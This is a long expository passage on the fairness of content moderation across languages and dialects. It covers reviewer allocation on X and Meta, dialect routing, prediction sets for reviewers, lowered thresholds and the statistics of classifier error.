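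The models mostly made the same mistakes, although the researchers had expected such different designs to make different ones. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% if their mistakes had been independent. They repeated 86.5% of Decider's, compared with an expected 48%. Passing uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model, even when the thresholds were chosen using the correct answers. The language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the first-stage models, and the more expensive ones didn't help more.

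Some of these apparent errors may be differences in rating standards. Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did on most of the scales, perhaps because people followed unwritten conventions about what deserves a high rating. If so, the models all differ from people in the same consistent way, which is easier to correct than a lack of knowledge. The same thing could happen in moderation if several models rate a dialect as ruder than its speakers do.

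*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors overlap more when both are accurate, and when they share a developer or an underlying architecture. A platform may therefore learn less from a second model if it buys both from the same company. Switching companies helps only to the extent that the new company has data the first lacks. In languages where models do no better than guessing, as with the reward models described earlier, a second model may often disagree with the first, but its disagreements carry no information about harm.

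To find out whether a second model is worth adding, a platform can collect Kiswahili posts that the classifier got wrong and count how many the second model gets right. It also has to count how many correct decisions the second model would reverse. Native speakers have to determine the right answers for these tests, but a few hundred well-chosen errors would be enough to reveal an overlap in errors as large as the one Rao and Callison-Burch found.

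### Showing reviewers the model's uncertainty

Software can also support a reviewer by listing the model's plausible answers. Such a list is called a prediction set, and it includes the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The list has to be longer when the model is less certain.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested such lists with 600 people. Participants had to identify someone's occupation from a photo or a short biography, or the emotion in a recorded voice. For each task, a quarter of the participants got no help. The others got lists that included the right answer 90% of the time on average, lists that did so 90% of the time for each group, or lists of every answer whose probability passed a single cutoff.

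The lists usually improved accuracy, but not equally for every group of people in the photos, biographies and recordings. The table shows how much more the lists improved the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) for the group that benefited most than for the group that benefited least. A value of 1 means the lists helped equally with every group.

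| Task | 90% right on average | 90% right for each group | Single cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photos, grouped by age | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Biographies, grouped by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Voices, grouped by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

Making the lists equally reliable for every group increased the gap between groups in all three tasks. The photo model was less accurate for older people, so their lists had to be longer to include the correct answer 90% of the time, and a long list isn't much help. With these lists, the odds of identifying an occupation correctly were 37% higher than without help for the youngest group but 9% lower for older people, though that decrease could be due to chance.

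Cresswell and colleagues recommend making lists equally long for every group instead. Their results support this for photos and voices but not for biographies, where the single cutoff produced lists of almost exactly the same length for men and women but had the largest gap of the three. Equal length seems a reasonable starting point, but a platform would still need to test whether it made reviewers' decisions more equal.

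In moderation, a list can contain only two answers, harmful and harmless. When the model's confidence is low, the list includes both, which doesn't help the reviewer decide. If a platform made its lists equally reliable in every language, reviewers would probably see both answers more often in Kiswahili than in English. Most of the help would go to English reviewers, who may already have an easier job.

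*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) uses the term "private signals" for information that a decision-maker has and the model lacks. A reviewer's knowledge of the dialect is one such signal, and a warning that the model's prediction is uncertain could be a useful reason to rely on that knowledge. For someone like Tsegay, who couldn't understand the videos, the same warning would only confirm that neither he nor the model had a reliable answer.

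### Asking for documents

Sometimes a request doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. A request to find a security flaw in a program can look the same whether it comes from someone defending the program or someone attacking it, and a second reviewer or model may not be able to tell which by rereading it. This is why some AI developers let cybersecurity and biomedical organizations apply for access to models with fewer restrictions. Applicants supply evidence of who they are and what they do, and approved users can get help that a general-purpose chatbot would refuse.

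This resembles the check on loan applicants in the work by Cai and colleagues, because it can turn a refusal into an approval. It has the same weakness if the people with the least information on file also have the fewest documents. An established hospital can easily prove that it does medical research, but an independent security researcher in Nairobi may have the skills and a legitimate purpose without an employer to vouch for them.

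Suppose that 90% of applicants in each of two countries are legitimate, and that no dishonest applicant can produce the required documents. In the first country, 95% of legitimate applicants can produce them, compared with 40% in the second. Among applicants without documents, about 31% are legitimate in the first country and 84% in the second. Refusing everyone without documents would therefore be fairly accurate in the first country but wrong most of the time in the second.

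A developer could accept other evidence, such as published research, earlier reports of security flaws or a reference from a local university. Each extra option makes approval possible for more people but also gives dishonest applicants something else to forge. Document checks therefore also need staff who know the local institutions, since they would be better at spotting forgeries.

Age checks raise a similar problem. Some services estimate a user's age from their behaviour, restrict accounts that seem to belong to children, and let adults correct mistakes with an identity document or a photo of their face. These checks can affect many people. TikTok suspended 108,752 accounts in Kenya between October and December 2025 and suspected that 93,704 of them (86%) belonged to users under 13, according to We Are Tech Africa's *TikTok Removed Over 820,000 Videos in Kenya in Three Months* (2026).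 The figures don't show how many of those users were actually under 13.

Correcting a mistake may be hardest for teenagers. Kenya issues national identity cards only at 18, so a 14-year-old who is old enough to use TikTok won't have one. A user could submit a photo instead, but another model would then have to estimate their age from it, and that model can't be expected to reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old. Adults who post anonymously, for example to criticize a government, may have documents but also good reasons not to hand them over.

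### Delay, privacy and heavier enforcement

Even a check that ends in the right decision can harm the person examined. Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts in Swahili, mostly about politics, found one morning in February 2025 that his TikTok account was gone. Chamisa reports that TikTok restored it after he appealed, but he never found out why it had disappeared or come back. A political video loses much of its value if it returns after the debate is over, even if the platform counts the appeal as a success.

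If posts have to wait for approval, targeted re-evaluation makes delays more common for some groups. In the test by Yao and colleagues, a single confidence threshold caused more needless reviews in Swahili than in English. A platform can reduce this burden by leaving posts up while reviewers examine them, but genuine threats then stay up longer too.

Review also intrudes on privacy. To decide whether a comment is a threat or a joke between friends, a reviewer may have to read the rest of the conversation, including messages from people nobody suspects. Even a dialect label can be sensitive. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, the label led workers to think about the author's race. A platform that stored such labels would have a record of its guesses about millions of users.

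User reports can direct this scrutiny at particular people. Elswah and colleagues found that users in North and East Africa organize mass reporting, sometimes to get abuse removed after the normal process has failed and sometimes to silence others. Sugebo (2026), in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, alleges that mass reporting has led to the removal of Ethiopian creators' legitimate content. The allegation is plausible, because a reviewer who can't understand a video and relies on the number of reports, as Tsegay did, will tend to remove videos that organized groups report.

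More scrutiny can mean more enforcement. TikTok removed about 820,000 videos in Kenya in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 450,000 in the first. The increase may reflect more videos, more violations or stricter moderation, so it isn't evidence of unfair treatment. A count of removals also can't show that users are safer. According to We Are Tech Africa, TikTok's moderators removed 98.4% of the violating videos within 24 hours, but this figure doesn't measure how quickly wrongly removed videos are restored.

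Some Quechua speakers told Elswah and colleagues that they posted in Quechua because platforms often left it unmoderated, so they could say things that might be removed in Spanish. Quechua speakers also reported more harassment when they used the language. If platforms started checking Quechua posts for harm, speakers could gain protection from harassment but lose a place to speak freely.

### Checking flagged posts and searching for missed ones

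The balance between these effects depends on which posts the platform re-evaluates. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 Kiswahili posts, 300 are harmful. The classifier flags 300 posts, of which 100 are harmful. With a better score, the platform can also select 1,000 unflagged posts for re-evaluation, including another 100 harmful ones. The platform automatically removes any flagged post that isn't reviewed. The table shows the results for the two imperfect reviewers described at the start of this section.

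| Posts reviewed | Reviewer knows the dialect: harmful removed | Harmless removed | Reviewer doesn't know it: harmful removed | Harmless removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged posts | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Selected unflagged posts | 190 | 245 | 160 | 380 |
| Both | 180 | 55 | 120 | 220 |

Checking only the flagged posts restores most of the harmless ones but slightly lowers the detection rate, because even a good reviewer sometimes restores a harmful post. Searching the unflagged posts nearly doubles the harm caught by a platform with a good reviewer, but it also removes 45 harmless posts that would otherwise have stayed up. Another 855 harmless posts stay up, but the people who wrote them still had their posts examined.

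If the reviewers know the dialect, doing both raises the detection rate from 33% to 60% and cuts wrongful removals from 200 to 55. If they don't, detection rises only to 40%, and there are more wrongful removals than with no review. Speakers of the language would then get extra scrutiny meant to protect them equally, but little added protection.

A second opinion can reduce the harm from searching. Suppose the platform removes an unflagged post only if two reviewers who know the dialect agree, and that their mistakes are independent. The second reviewer checks only the 135 posts that the first wanted to remove. The platform then removes 81 harmful posts instead of 90, but wrongly removes about 2 harmless ones instead of 45. Two reviewers who don't know the dialect would catch 36 harmful posts and wrongly remove 36 harmless ones, even if their mistakes were independent. In practice they would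 probably do worse, because two Kenyans who have never heard a Tanzanian expression are likely to misunderstand it in the same way.

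## How platforms divide reviewers among languages

Platforms have to decide how many reviewers to assign to each language, and they rarely explain how. The most detailed outside evidence comes from Twitter, now X. Tonneau and colleagues checked how much hate speech had disappeared from the platform in eight languages, then simulated how much its reviewers could have caught.

### One day of tweets

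The researchers used a record of every public tweet from 24 hours in September 2022, with each tweet saved about ten minutes after it appeared. For each of the eight languages, and for each of four countries where most tweets are in English, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 by a method that favoured tweets with many early likes, replies and shares. Three native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 tweets according to Twitter's hate speech policy.

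Of the 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages, 706 were hateful, which is the 0.29% cited earlier. The share ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. The annotators often disagreed about whether a tweet was hateful, merely offensive or neither. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 9% of them. Another 12% were gone, but either Twitter or the author could have deleted those. Twitter was evidently able to remove some kinds of content in large amounts, since scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than similar neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Hate speech and calls for violence were about as likely to disappear as neutral tweets, with 12 of 60 calls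 for violence gone.

The audit is less informative about differences between languages. The share of hateful tweets that disappeared was 26% in English and 9% in Portuguese, but the samples contained only 58 and 32 tweets, too few to reliably detect gaps smaller than about 18 points. In Arabic, Twitter suspended 27% of all accounts in the sample but only 12% of those that had posted hate speech. It was therefore enforcing some rules in Arabic, probably those against spam and adult content. However, the 12% figure comes from only 75 accounts, and its difference from the English figure could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

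### What the reviewers could have caught

Tonneau and colleagues then asked whether better use of classifiers and reviewers could have removed more hate speech. The public classifiers they tested were too inaccurate to remove tweets on their own. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38% were rude without attacking a protected group. The language model GPT-5.1 did no better, because it found much of the hate speech only by flagging many other tweets. But the classifiers ranked tweets well enough for platforms to use the ranking to decide what reviewers should read first.

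In the simulation, reviewers in each language work down a ranked list until their time runs out. Each tweet's place depends on its hate score, h, and on its engagement, e, meaning the number of likes, replies and shares in its first ten minutes:

rank score = h × log(1 + e)

A tweet with a hate score of 0.3 and nine interactions gets a rank score of about 0.7, while a tweet with a hate score of 0.9 and no interactions gets zero. This ranking makes sense if the aim is to reduce how much hate speech people see, because 11% of the hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement and two-thirds received none. But it puts a threat at the bottom of the list if only the target has read it.

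Each reviewer handles 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three reviewers look at every tweet, so the work of one reviewer settles about 267 tweets a day. X's first report under the EU's Digital Services Act, from October 2023, listed 81 moderators who worked in German. The researchers assumed that 31% of them dealt with hate speech, because that was its share of X's manual decisions in 2024. Those 25 people could settle about 6,700 tweets a day, or 0.5% of all German tweets. If they worked from hate scores alone, they would reach about a quarter of the hateful tweets.

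The reported number of reviewers would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages with published numbers, if tweets were ranked using a method that includes engagement. Exposure means the share of all engagement with hateful tweets. The reduction was close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, so it must have averaged about 50% in English, French and German. Arabic needed at least ten times as many reviewers as German for a comparable result, because there are far more Arabic tweets and the classifier ranks them less well.

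To prevent 80% of exposure in all eight languages, X would need 21,665 full-time positions, which would cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Under the study's wage assumptions, about 2,000 of those positions would cover English, French and German, and the other roughly nine-tenths would cover the remaining five languages.

Reviewers find much less hate per post as they go down a classifier's ranked list. *HateDay* (2024) simulated reviews without using engagement. It is an earlier paper that used the same day of tweets and also counted hate over politics. Reviewing the top 1% of tweets caught 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages. Reviewing the top 10% caught 70% to 90%, except in Turkish, where it caught 40%. On Nigerian Twitter, *NaijaHate* (2024) found that reviewing the top 1% caught 60% of the hate and reviewing the next 9% added 16 percentage points. So a language with hardly any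 reviewers may have the most to gain from a few more, provided its classifier ranks hateful posts near the top.

### Moving reviewers between languages

X would find more hate speech in total by moving reviewers out of English if an extra reviewer in another language would find more hateful tweets than the last reviewer added in English does. Few people who review English can also judge Arabic, so in practice the company would be moving money and hiring different people.

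The volumes in the table combine each language's share of all tweets with the figure of 51 million English tweets a day from *HateDay*.

| Language | Tweets a day | Hateful share | Average precision | Assumed hourly wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 51 million | 0.19% | 0.11 | $20.00 |
| Spanish | 12 million | 0.32% | 0.28 | $10.94 |
| Arabic | 12 million | 0.25% | 0.08 | $4.53 |
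| Portuguese | 10 million | 0.11% | 0.21 | $9.60 |
| Indonesian | 5 million | 0.12% | 0.08 | $6.96 |
| Turkish | 4 million | 0.50% | 0.02 | $5.88 |
| French | 3 million | 0.60% | 0.31 | $15.67 |
| German | 1.3 million | 0.25% | 0.12 | $15.15 |

Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks hateful tweets above others. For each hateful tweet, it takes the share of tweets from the top of the list down to that one that are hateful, then averages those shares. If the only two hateful tweets are ranked first and fourth, the shares are 100% and 50%, and the average precision is 0.75. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of all tweets that are hateful, so the classifier scores 87 times as high as a random ranking in Spanish but only four times as high in Turkish.

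*X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (Dutch News, 2023) reports that all 2,294 of X's moderators worked in English, while 81 spoke German, 52 French and 41 Portuguese. The Daily Dot adds that 20 worked in Spanish. Under the simulation's assumptions, the moderators could review about 0.37% of English tweets, 0.5% of German, 0.15% of French, 0.03% of Portuguese and 0.01% of Spanish.

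Spanish looks like the best place to add reviewers. Reviewers saw about 25% of the hateful tweets in German, the highest share in any language. If they saw no larger a share in English, at most 13% of the English tweets they read were hateful, and probably fewer towards the end of the list. In Spanish, reviewers had barely started on the list, and the average precision of 0.28 suggests that a much larger share of the next tweets would be hateful. That share might be 20%, compared with 10% for the last English tweets. Moving 100 reviewer positions from English to Spanish would then find about 5,300 more hateful tweets a day in Spanish and miss about 2,700 more in English, which would also narrow the gap between the languages.

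The direction of that result is more certain than its size. In a sample of 30,000 tweets, reviewing 0.01% means reading about four, and one of those four was apparently hateful, so the true share of hateful tweets near the top of the Spanish list is very uncertain. The calculation also counts tweets rather than views, and the English tweets quite possibly get more views.

Whether X would find more hate speech by shifting resources from English to Arabic may depend on whether it shifts reviewers or budget. Judging by average precision, a reviewer would probably find slightly fewer hateful tweets in Arabic than in English. But the study assumes Egyptian wages for Arabic, so one English reviewer's pay would hire more than four Arabic reviewers, and X might find about three times as much hate speech for the same money. That advantage would shrink if X also hired people who know Gulf or Maghrebi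 dialects, which it would need for accurate decisions.

Moving reviewers into Turkish would probably lower the total amount of hate speech caught, even though they would be cheap and hate speech is common there, because the classifier can't pick out the tweets they should review. Annotators agreed more in Turkish than in any of the other seven languages, so unusual ambiguity in Turkish hate speech is unlikely to be the problem. X could probably do more for Turkish speakers by improving the classifier first. *HateDay* suggests starting with the targets of hate that datasets cover, because classifiers did better in languages where research datasets covered the same targets as real tweets, while the amount of labelled data made no clear difference.

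These estimates can help platforms find more hate speech with a given number of reviewers, but they don't show that the reviews are worth their cost. If missing a harmful post is considered ten times as bad as paying for one review, the earlier value-of-review rule justifies having three people read a post only when it has at least a 30% chance of being harmful. Few tweets in any of these languages would meet that threshold. Using one reviewer per tweet would lower the threshold to 10%, but more of the decisions would be wrong.

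### How far to trust the simulation

The results depend heavily on the assumptions about reviewers. If one reviewer instead of three read each tweet, and reviewers read 200 tweets an hour instead of 100, the same 80% reduction in exposure would take 3,611 positions instead of 21,665 and cost 1.3% of revenue. The cost was 2.9% in an earlier version of the paper. Estimates for single languages are even noisier. In German, preventing 80% of exposure costs more than reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, although the study's main argument is that preventing exposure should be much cheaper.

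The simulation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and remove every hateful tweet before more people see it. It uses engagement from the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure how much exposure the reviewers prevent, but that engagement has already happened by the time a platform can measure it. The results therefore depend on the assumption that tweets with high engagement in their first ten minutes continue to get high engagement.

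Some of the errors probably make the platform look worse than it was. Twitter could use private classifiers, users' histories and reports, which the researchers didn't have. It also had more staff in September 2022 than X reported a year later, after Elon Musk bought the company and laid off much of the workforce. But the English figure counts X's whole team, including people who also worked in German or Spanish, so it overstates how many were available for English.

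In its next report, X had almost 20% fewer moderators, and they covered seven EU languages, down from 11, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*. Euronews (2024) reported that X no longer had reviewers for Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian or Polish, and quoted a company representative who said that automated tools were more effective than people. Language models have improved since GPT-5.1, and a model that could reliably make moderation decisions itself would change how platforms need to divide reviewers among languages.

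### Reviewers per post on other platforms

X is an extreme case, but other companies also staff their languages unevenly. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), Tonneau and others compared six companies' staffing reports from 2023 and 2024. YouTube, Meta and TikTok had reviewers for nearly every official EU language, but the other three had large gaps. According to The Media Leader's summary of the study, *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, 16 million of X's EU users (14%) were in countries whose national language had no reviewers. The figures were 8 million for LinkedIn (16%) and 7 million for Snapchat (7%).

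The researchers could also estimate how much content each language had on X and YouTube. X employed 27 moderators per million daily posts in English, and about two per million in Portuguese (9% of the English rate), Arabic (7%) and Spanish (7%). On YouTube, these three languages averaged 55% of the English rate, while most other European languages had more reviewers per video than English.

Some of the unevenness seems to arise because platforms hire at least one reviewer per language, however little the language is used. X had about as many reviewers for Italian as for Bulgarian, although it had 78 times as many posts in Italian. A single reviewer is useful because someone has to be able to read urgent reports, but one person can't cover nights, weekends and holidays, let alone several dialects.

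The number of reviewers per post is also a poor measure of need, because it ignores how common harm is. French had fairly many reviewers per post on X, but French tweets were more than five times as likely to be hateful as Portuguese ones. By our calculation from the 2023 staffing figures, French had slightly fewer reviewers per hateful tweet than Portuguese, while English and German each had roughly eight times as many as French.

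Counts from different companies are also hard to compare. According to INACH, a network of organizations that monitor online hate, TikTok listed 532 people for German and 509 for French, many times more than X. But DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) points out that TikTok and Meta also had staff outside the EU working in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so their EU figures may understate their coverage of those three languages. X's figures wouldn't be understated in this way if they cover its global team. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* quotes X as saying that its 1,849 moderators, a later total, weren't assigned only to EU matters.

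Regulation may reinforce the pattern. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of global revenue, and Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure in French and German would cost X 0.8% of its revenue. A company worried about fines has good reason to pay for that, but much less reason to pay for moderation in Arabic and Turkish, which are more expensive to moderate and aren't official EU languages. A College of Europe policy brief proposes extending the law to other widely used languages, starting with Arabic.

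Before anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka in 2018, calls for violence spread on Facebook in Sinhala, the country's most widely spoken language. According to APC, a consultancy that Meta hired to investigate found that the company had only two people to review Sinhala content. The riots reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. More reviewers might not have prevented the riots, but two people couldn't have kept up with posts in such a widely spoken language.

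### Extra review for prominent accounts

Companies also divide reviewers by who is posting. Under Meta's cross-check programme, if the ordinary system decided that a post by a listed politician, celebrity or business partner broke the rules, the post went to further reviewers before it could be taken down. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

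Meta's extra reviews were targeted re-evaluation, but Meta aimed them at people who were already well known to the company. They covered only posts that Meta was about to remove, so they couldn't catch harmful posts it had missed. In December 2022, the Oversight Board found that the reviews took more than five days on average. Harmful posts from prominent people could therefore stay up while most of their audience saw them.

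The Board concluded that Meta had built the programme mainly around its business interests. It advised Meta to give priority to speech that is important for human rights, such as journalists' work, and to handle it separately from business partners' posts. It also wanted Meta to hide posts with severe violations while they waited for review, and to hire enough reviewers to clear the backlog. This would keep the extra checks but direct them to people whose posts, if wrongly removed, would be a greater loss to public debate. Finding those people in every country would still be difficult, because an unknown reporter who writes in Kiswahili is easier to overlook than a famous one who writes in English.

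By then Meta had added a second form of cross-check that was open to any user's post. It ranked posts by factors such as their likely reach, the sensitivity of the topic and the chance that the removal was a mistake. This ranking is close to the value-of-review rule and fairer than a list of names. But its estimate of the chance of a mistake is probably least accurate in the languages and dialects that the classifier handles poorly, so it may rank wrongful removals in them too low.

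### Arabic, Hebrew and routing by dialect

After fighting between Israelis and Palestinians in May 2021, Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to examine how it had moderated posts about the conflict. The consultancy's 2022 report found that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Its systems therefore flagged far more Arabic posts, both correctly and incorrectly, while hostile Hebrew posts were more likely to stay up unless someone reported them. The consultancy found that the effects were biased but found no intent to discriminate.

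The extra attention Arabic received led to more wrongful removals of its speakers' posts, although a count of reviewers or classifiers would have made it look like the better served of the two languages. This happened partly because Arabic posts didn't always reach reviewers who understood the dialect. According to the report, the Arabic classifier was also probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because it was trained on decisions by reviewers who misunderstood the dialect.

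The consultancy recommended sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect, which could improve decisions without additional staff. Suppose two dialects have 100 harmful posts each, and half of the reviewers know one dialect while half know the other. As in the earlier example, a reviewer misses 10% of harmful posts in a familiar dialect and 40% in an unfamiliar one. If the platform assigns posts at random, the reviewers catch 150 of the 200. If every post goes to a reviewer who knows its dialect, they catch 180. Software that identifies the dialect correctly 80% of the time would raise the total from 150 to 168 and also reduce wrongful removals.

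The gain would be smaller in practice, because short posts often contain few signs of dialect and separate queues can leave some reviewers idle while others fall behind. Still, better routing doesn't require any group to give up reviewers, as moving them between languages does. Interviews by Elswah and colleagues, published three years after the report, suggest that platforms were still not matching posts to reviewers by dialect, since Tunisians were reviewing posts from the Gulf.

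### Replacing reviewers with AI

Meta has since moved towards using fewer reviewers in every language. In March 2026 it began rolling out more advanced AI systems for moderation more widely. According to APC, it announced 8,000 layoffs in May, including some in the teams responsible for safety on its platforms.

According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, employees told the Guardian in November that the change had gone badly. They said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts wrongly. They also said users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams had shrunk to between half and two-thirds of their former size. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which also summarizes the Guardian's report,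 describes larger cuts, of half to two-thirds.

Meta replied with the test results mentioned earlier, in which its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average, and added that users can appeal. Accuracy in smaller languages can fall sharply even when the average improves. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 in English and 10 in all other languages. If the AI systems make 72 in English and 15 in the other languages, the total falls by 13%, but mistakes outside English rise by half.

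The employees' reports are weak evidence of how often this happens, because they come from people whose colleagues have lost their jobs, and staff are more likely to hear about mistakes than about correct decisions. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. But such a count also rises when more people know where to report a takedown, and it does not show whether the takedowns were wrong.

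Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing results from the same tests in every language, with wrongful removals and missed violations listed separately. The results would also show which languages still need human reviewers. If the AI systems really are better than reviewers in English, Meta could spend part of the savings on reviewers for languages where the systems are worse.

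## Separate thresholds and new training data

Re-evaluation takes extra work for every post it covers. A platform can also reduce unequal detection by lowering the threshold for the group whose harm it misses, which takes almost no work, or by improving the classifier, which takes a lot of work at first but then helps with every later post.

### A lower threshold for one group

In the earlier example with two languages, about 16% of posts in each language are harmful. The signal strength is 0.8 in the first language and 0.4 in the second. With a threshold of 1 in both, the system catches 64% of harmful posts in the first language and 23% in the second. The table shows four ways to raise the 23%, with figures per 1,000 posts in the second language. In the third row, a reviewer checks the 207 posts that score between 0.4 and 1, missing 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly removing 5% of the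 harmless ones.

| Change in the second language | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Detection rate | False flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36 | 21 | 23% | 2.5% |
| Threshold lowered to 0.4 | 104 | 160 | 65% | 19% |
| Review of scores from 0.4 to 1 | 97 | 28 | 61% | 3.3% |
| Signal strength raised to 0.6 | 68 | 30 | 43% | 3.6% |
| Signal strength raised to 0.8 | 102 | 30 | 64% | 3.5% |

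Lowering the threshold closes the gap in detection, but it flags about two more harmless posts for each extra harmful one it catches. It adds no information, so the classifier still ranks the posts in the same order. Review and a stronger signal do add information, so they can catch more harmful posts with few extra false flags.

The lower threshold may still be a reasonable choice. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a miss, 2 for a wrongful removal and 1 for a review, doing nothing has a total loss of about 1,270. Lowering the threshold reduces the loss to about 870, and review reduces it to about 880. If a wrongful removal counts as 5 instead of 2, the loss is about 960 with review and about 1,350 with the lower threshold, which is slightly worse than doing nothing.

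Lowering the threshold for the second language also holds the two groups to different standards. The system then flags a post in the second language if it has at least a 22% chance of being harmful, but flags a post in the first language only if the chance is at least 50%. If the penalties are the same in both languages and the scores are calibrated, using the same threshold for everyone maximizes aggregate welfare. A platform that considers 22% enough evidence should therefore lower the threshold in the first language too.

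The trade-off gets worse when harm is rare. With a base rate of 0.3%, the same model catches about 24% of harmful posts in the first language, and about a third of its flags are wrong. Matching that detection rate in the second language would require flagging six times as many posts as in the first, and about 89% of those flags would be wrong. These figures are only rough because they lie so far from the mean.

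A separate threshold can correct a constant shift in a group's scores, as in the earlier dialect example, but many distortions affect only some of the posts about a group. In Wang and Song's tests, the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 wrongly flagged statements about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Raising the threshold for every post about Black people would let through more hate to fix a problem with a few expressions.

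### Meta's lower threshold in a crisis

Meta lowered its thresholds after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that the threshold for offensive content fell from 80% to 40%. According to the Oversight Board, the change was temporary and covered content from Israel and Gaza in all languages.

This made Meta less likely to miss violations, according to the Oversight Board, but it also led to wrongful removals. The additional removals were posts scored as having a 40% to 80% chance of breaking the rules, so if the scores were calibrated, between 20% and 60% of those removals were mistakes. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* describes two wrongly removed videos. One appeared to show the kidnapping of a woman on October 7, and the other the aftermath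 of a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Human moderators later restored both. Quartz reports that a classifier's score had also decided a user's appeal, with no human review.

Two cases don't show how common such mistakes were. But a second review can settle posts that score between 40% and 80%, and Meta's systems removed them without one. Meta had a practical reason to rely on thresholds. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold rise in comments, and a platform can change a threshold much faster than it can hire and train thousands of Arabic and Hebrew reviewers.

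### Richer data or a lower cutoff for borrowers

Under Reich's theorem, a lender can give creditworthy people in a group with a lower average repayment rate an equal chance of a loan only by selecting more people from that group or by predicting their repayment more accurately. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021), a later version of the same paper, compared the two approaches using a US government survey.

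A person counted as creditworthy if they had paid their rent, mortgage and utilities every month of 2014. The simulated lender predicted this from total assets, total debt and monthly income. About 55% of the people had studied beyond high school. At every possible cutoff, creditworthy people with less education were less likely to get a loan than those with more.

For the first remedy, the lender set a separate cutoff for each group so that creditworthy people in both had the same chance of a loan. For the second, it got much richer data on the less-educated applicants, including detailed household finances, family structure, food security and participation in social programmes. With the extra data, the lender's scores separated creditworthy applicants from the rest more accurately.

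Under each scheme, the lender chose the most profitable cutoffs allowed. With separate cutoffs, the two groups' detection rates became equal at a level between the original two, so fewer creditworthy people with more education got loans. With richer data, the rate for less-educated applicants rose further at most cutoffs, while the other group's rate hardly changed. The lender made more good loans and about the same number of bad ones. Its profit also rose, although Reich didn't subtract the cost of collecting the data.

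Richer data worked less well when the cutoff was very low. More information spreads scores out in both directions, so if almost every creditworthy applicant already gets a loan, it can push some of them below the cutoff.

Moderation usually uses high thresholds, so it resembles the conditions in which richer data did best. The result for separate cutoffs suggests a risk for platforms that must equalize detection rates and want to limit wrongful removals. Such a platform might raise its English threshold as well as lower its Kiswahili one, which would close some of the gap by catching fewer English threats.

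For a safety classifier, the equivalent of the lender's extra data could be the conversation around a post or past exchanges between the two users. Software could use this context for every post, without a reviewer. But Reich's extra data were already in the survey, so the test shows how useful such data are to a lender that has them. It doesn't show how many applicants would agree to tell a lender that they sometimes run short of food. People may also object to a classifier reading their earlier conversations.

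### What more examples can fix

Other gaps come from how a classifier learned. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's errors into three parts to tell the causes apart.

| Part | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | The facts available about each case don't settle the answer | More facts about each case |
| Bias | The model is too simple, or the wrong kind, for the group's patterns | A more suitable model |
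| Variance | The model depends too much on which examples it happened to learn from | More examples |

The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences in each part:

gap = |(noise₁ − noise₂) + (bias₁ − bias₂) + (variance₁ − variance₂)|

"Bias" has only its statistical meaning here, and a model can have plenty of it without any prejudice. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers often can't measure noise or bias directly, because they would need to know how well the best possible classifier could do. Chen and colleagues therefore look at how errors fall as the training set grows. With n examples, a group's error rate typically follows a curve of this form:

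error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as examples accumulate. The second, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

Suppose that β is ½, α is 2 and δ is 10% in both English and Kiswahili. With 10,000 English examples and 400 Kiswahili ones, the error rates are 12% and 20%. Collecting another 9,600 Kiswahili examples closes the gap. But if δ is 15% in Kiswahili, a gap of 5 points remains when both languages have the same number of examples, however large that number is.

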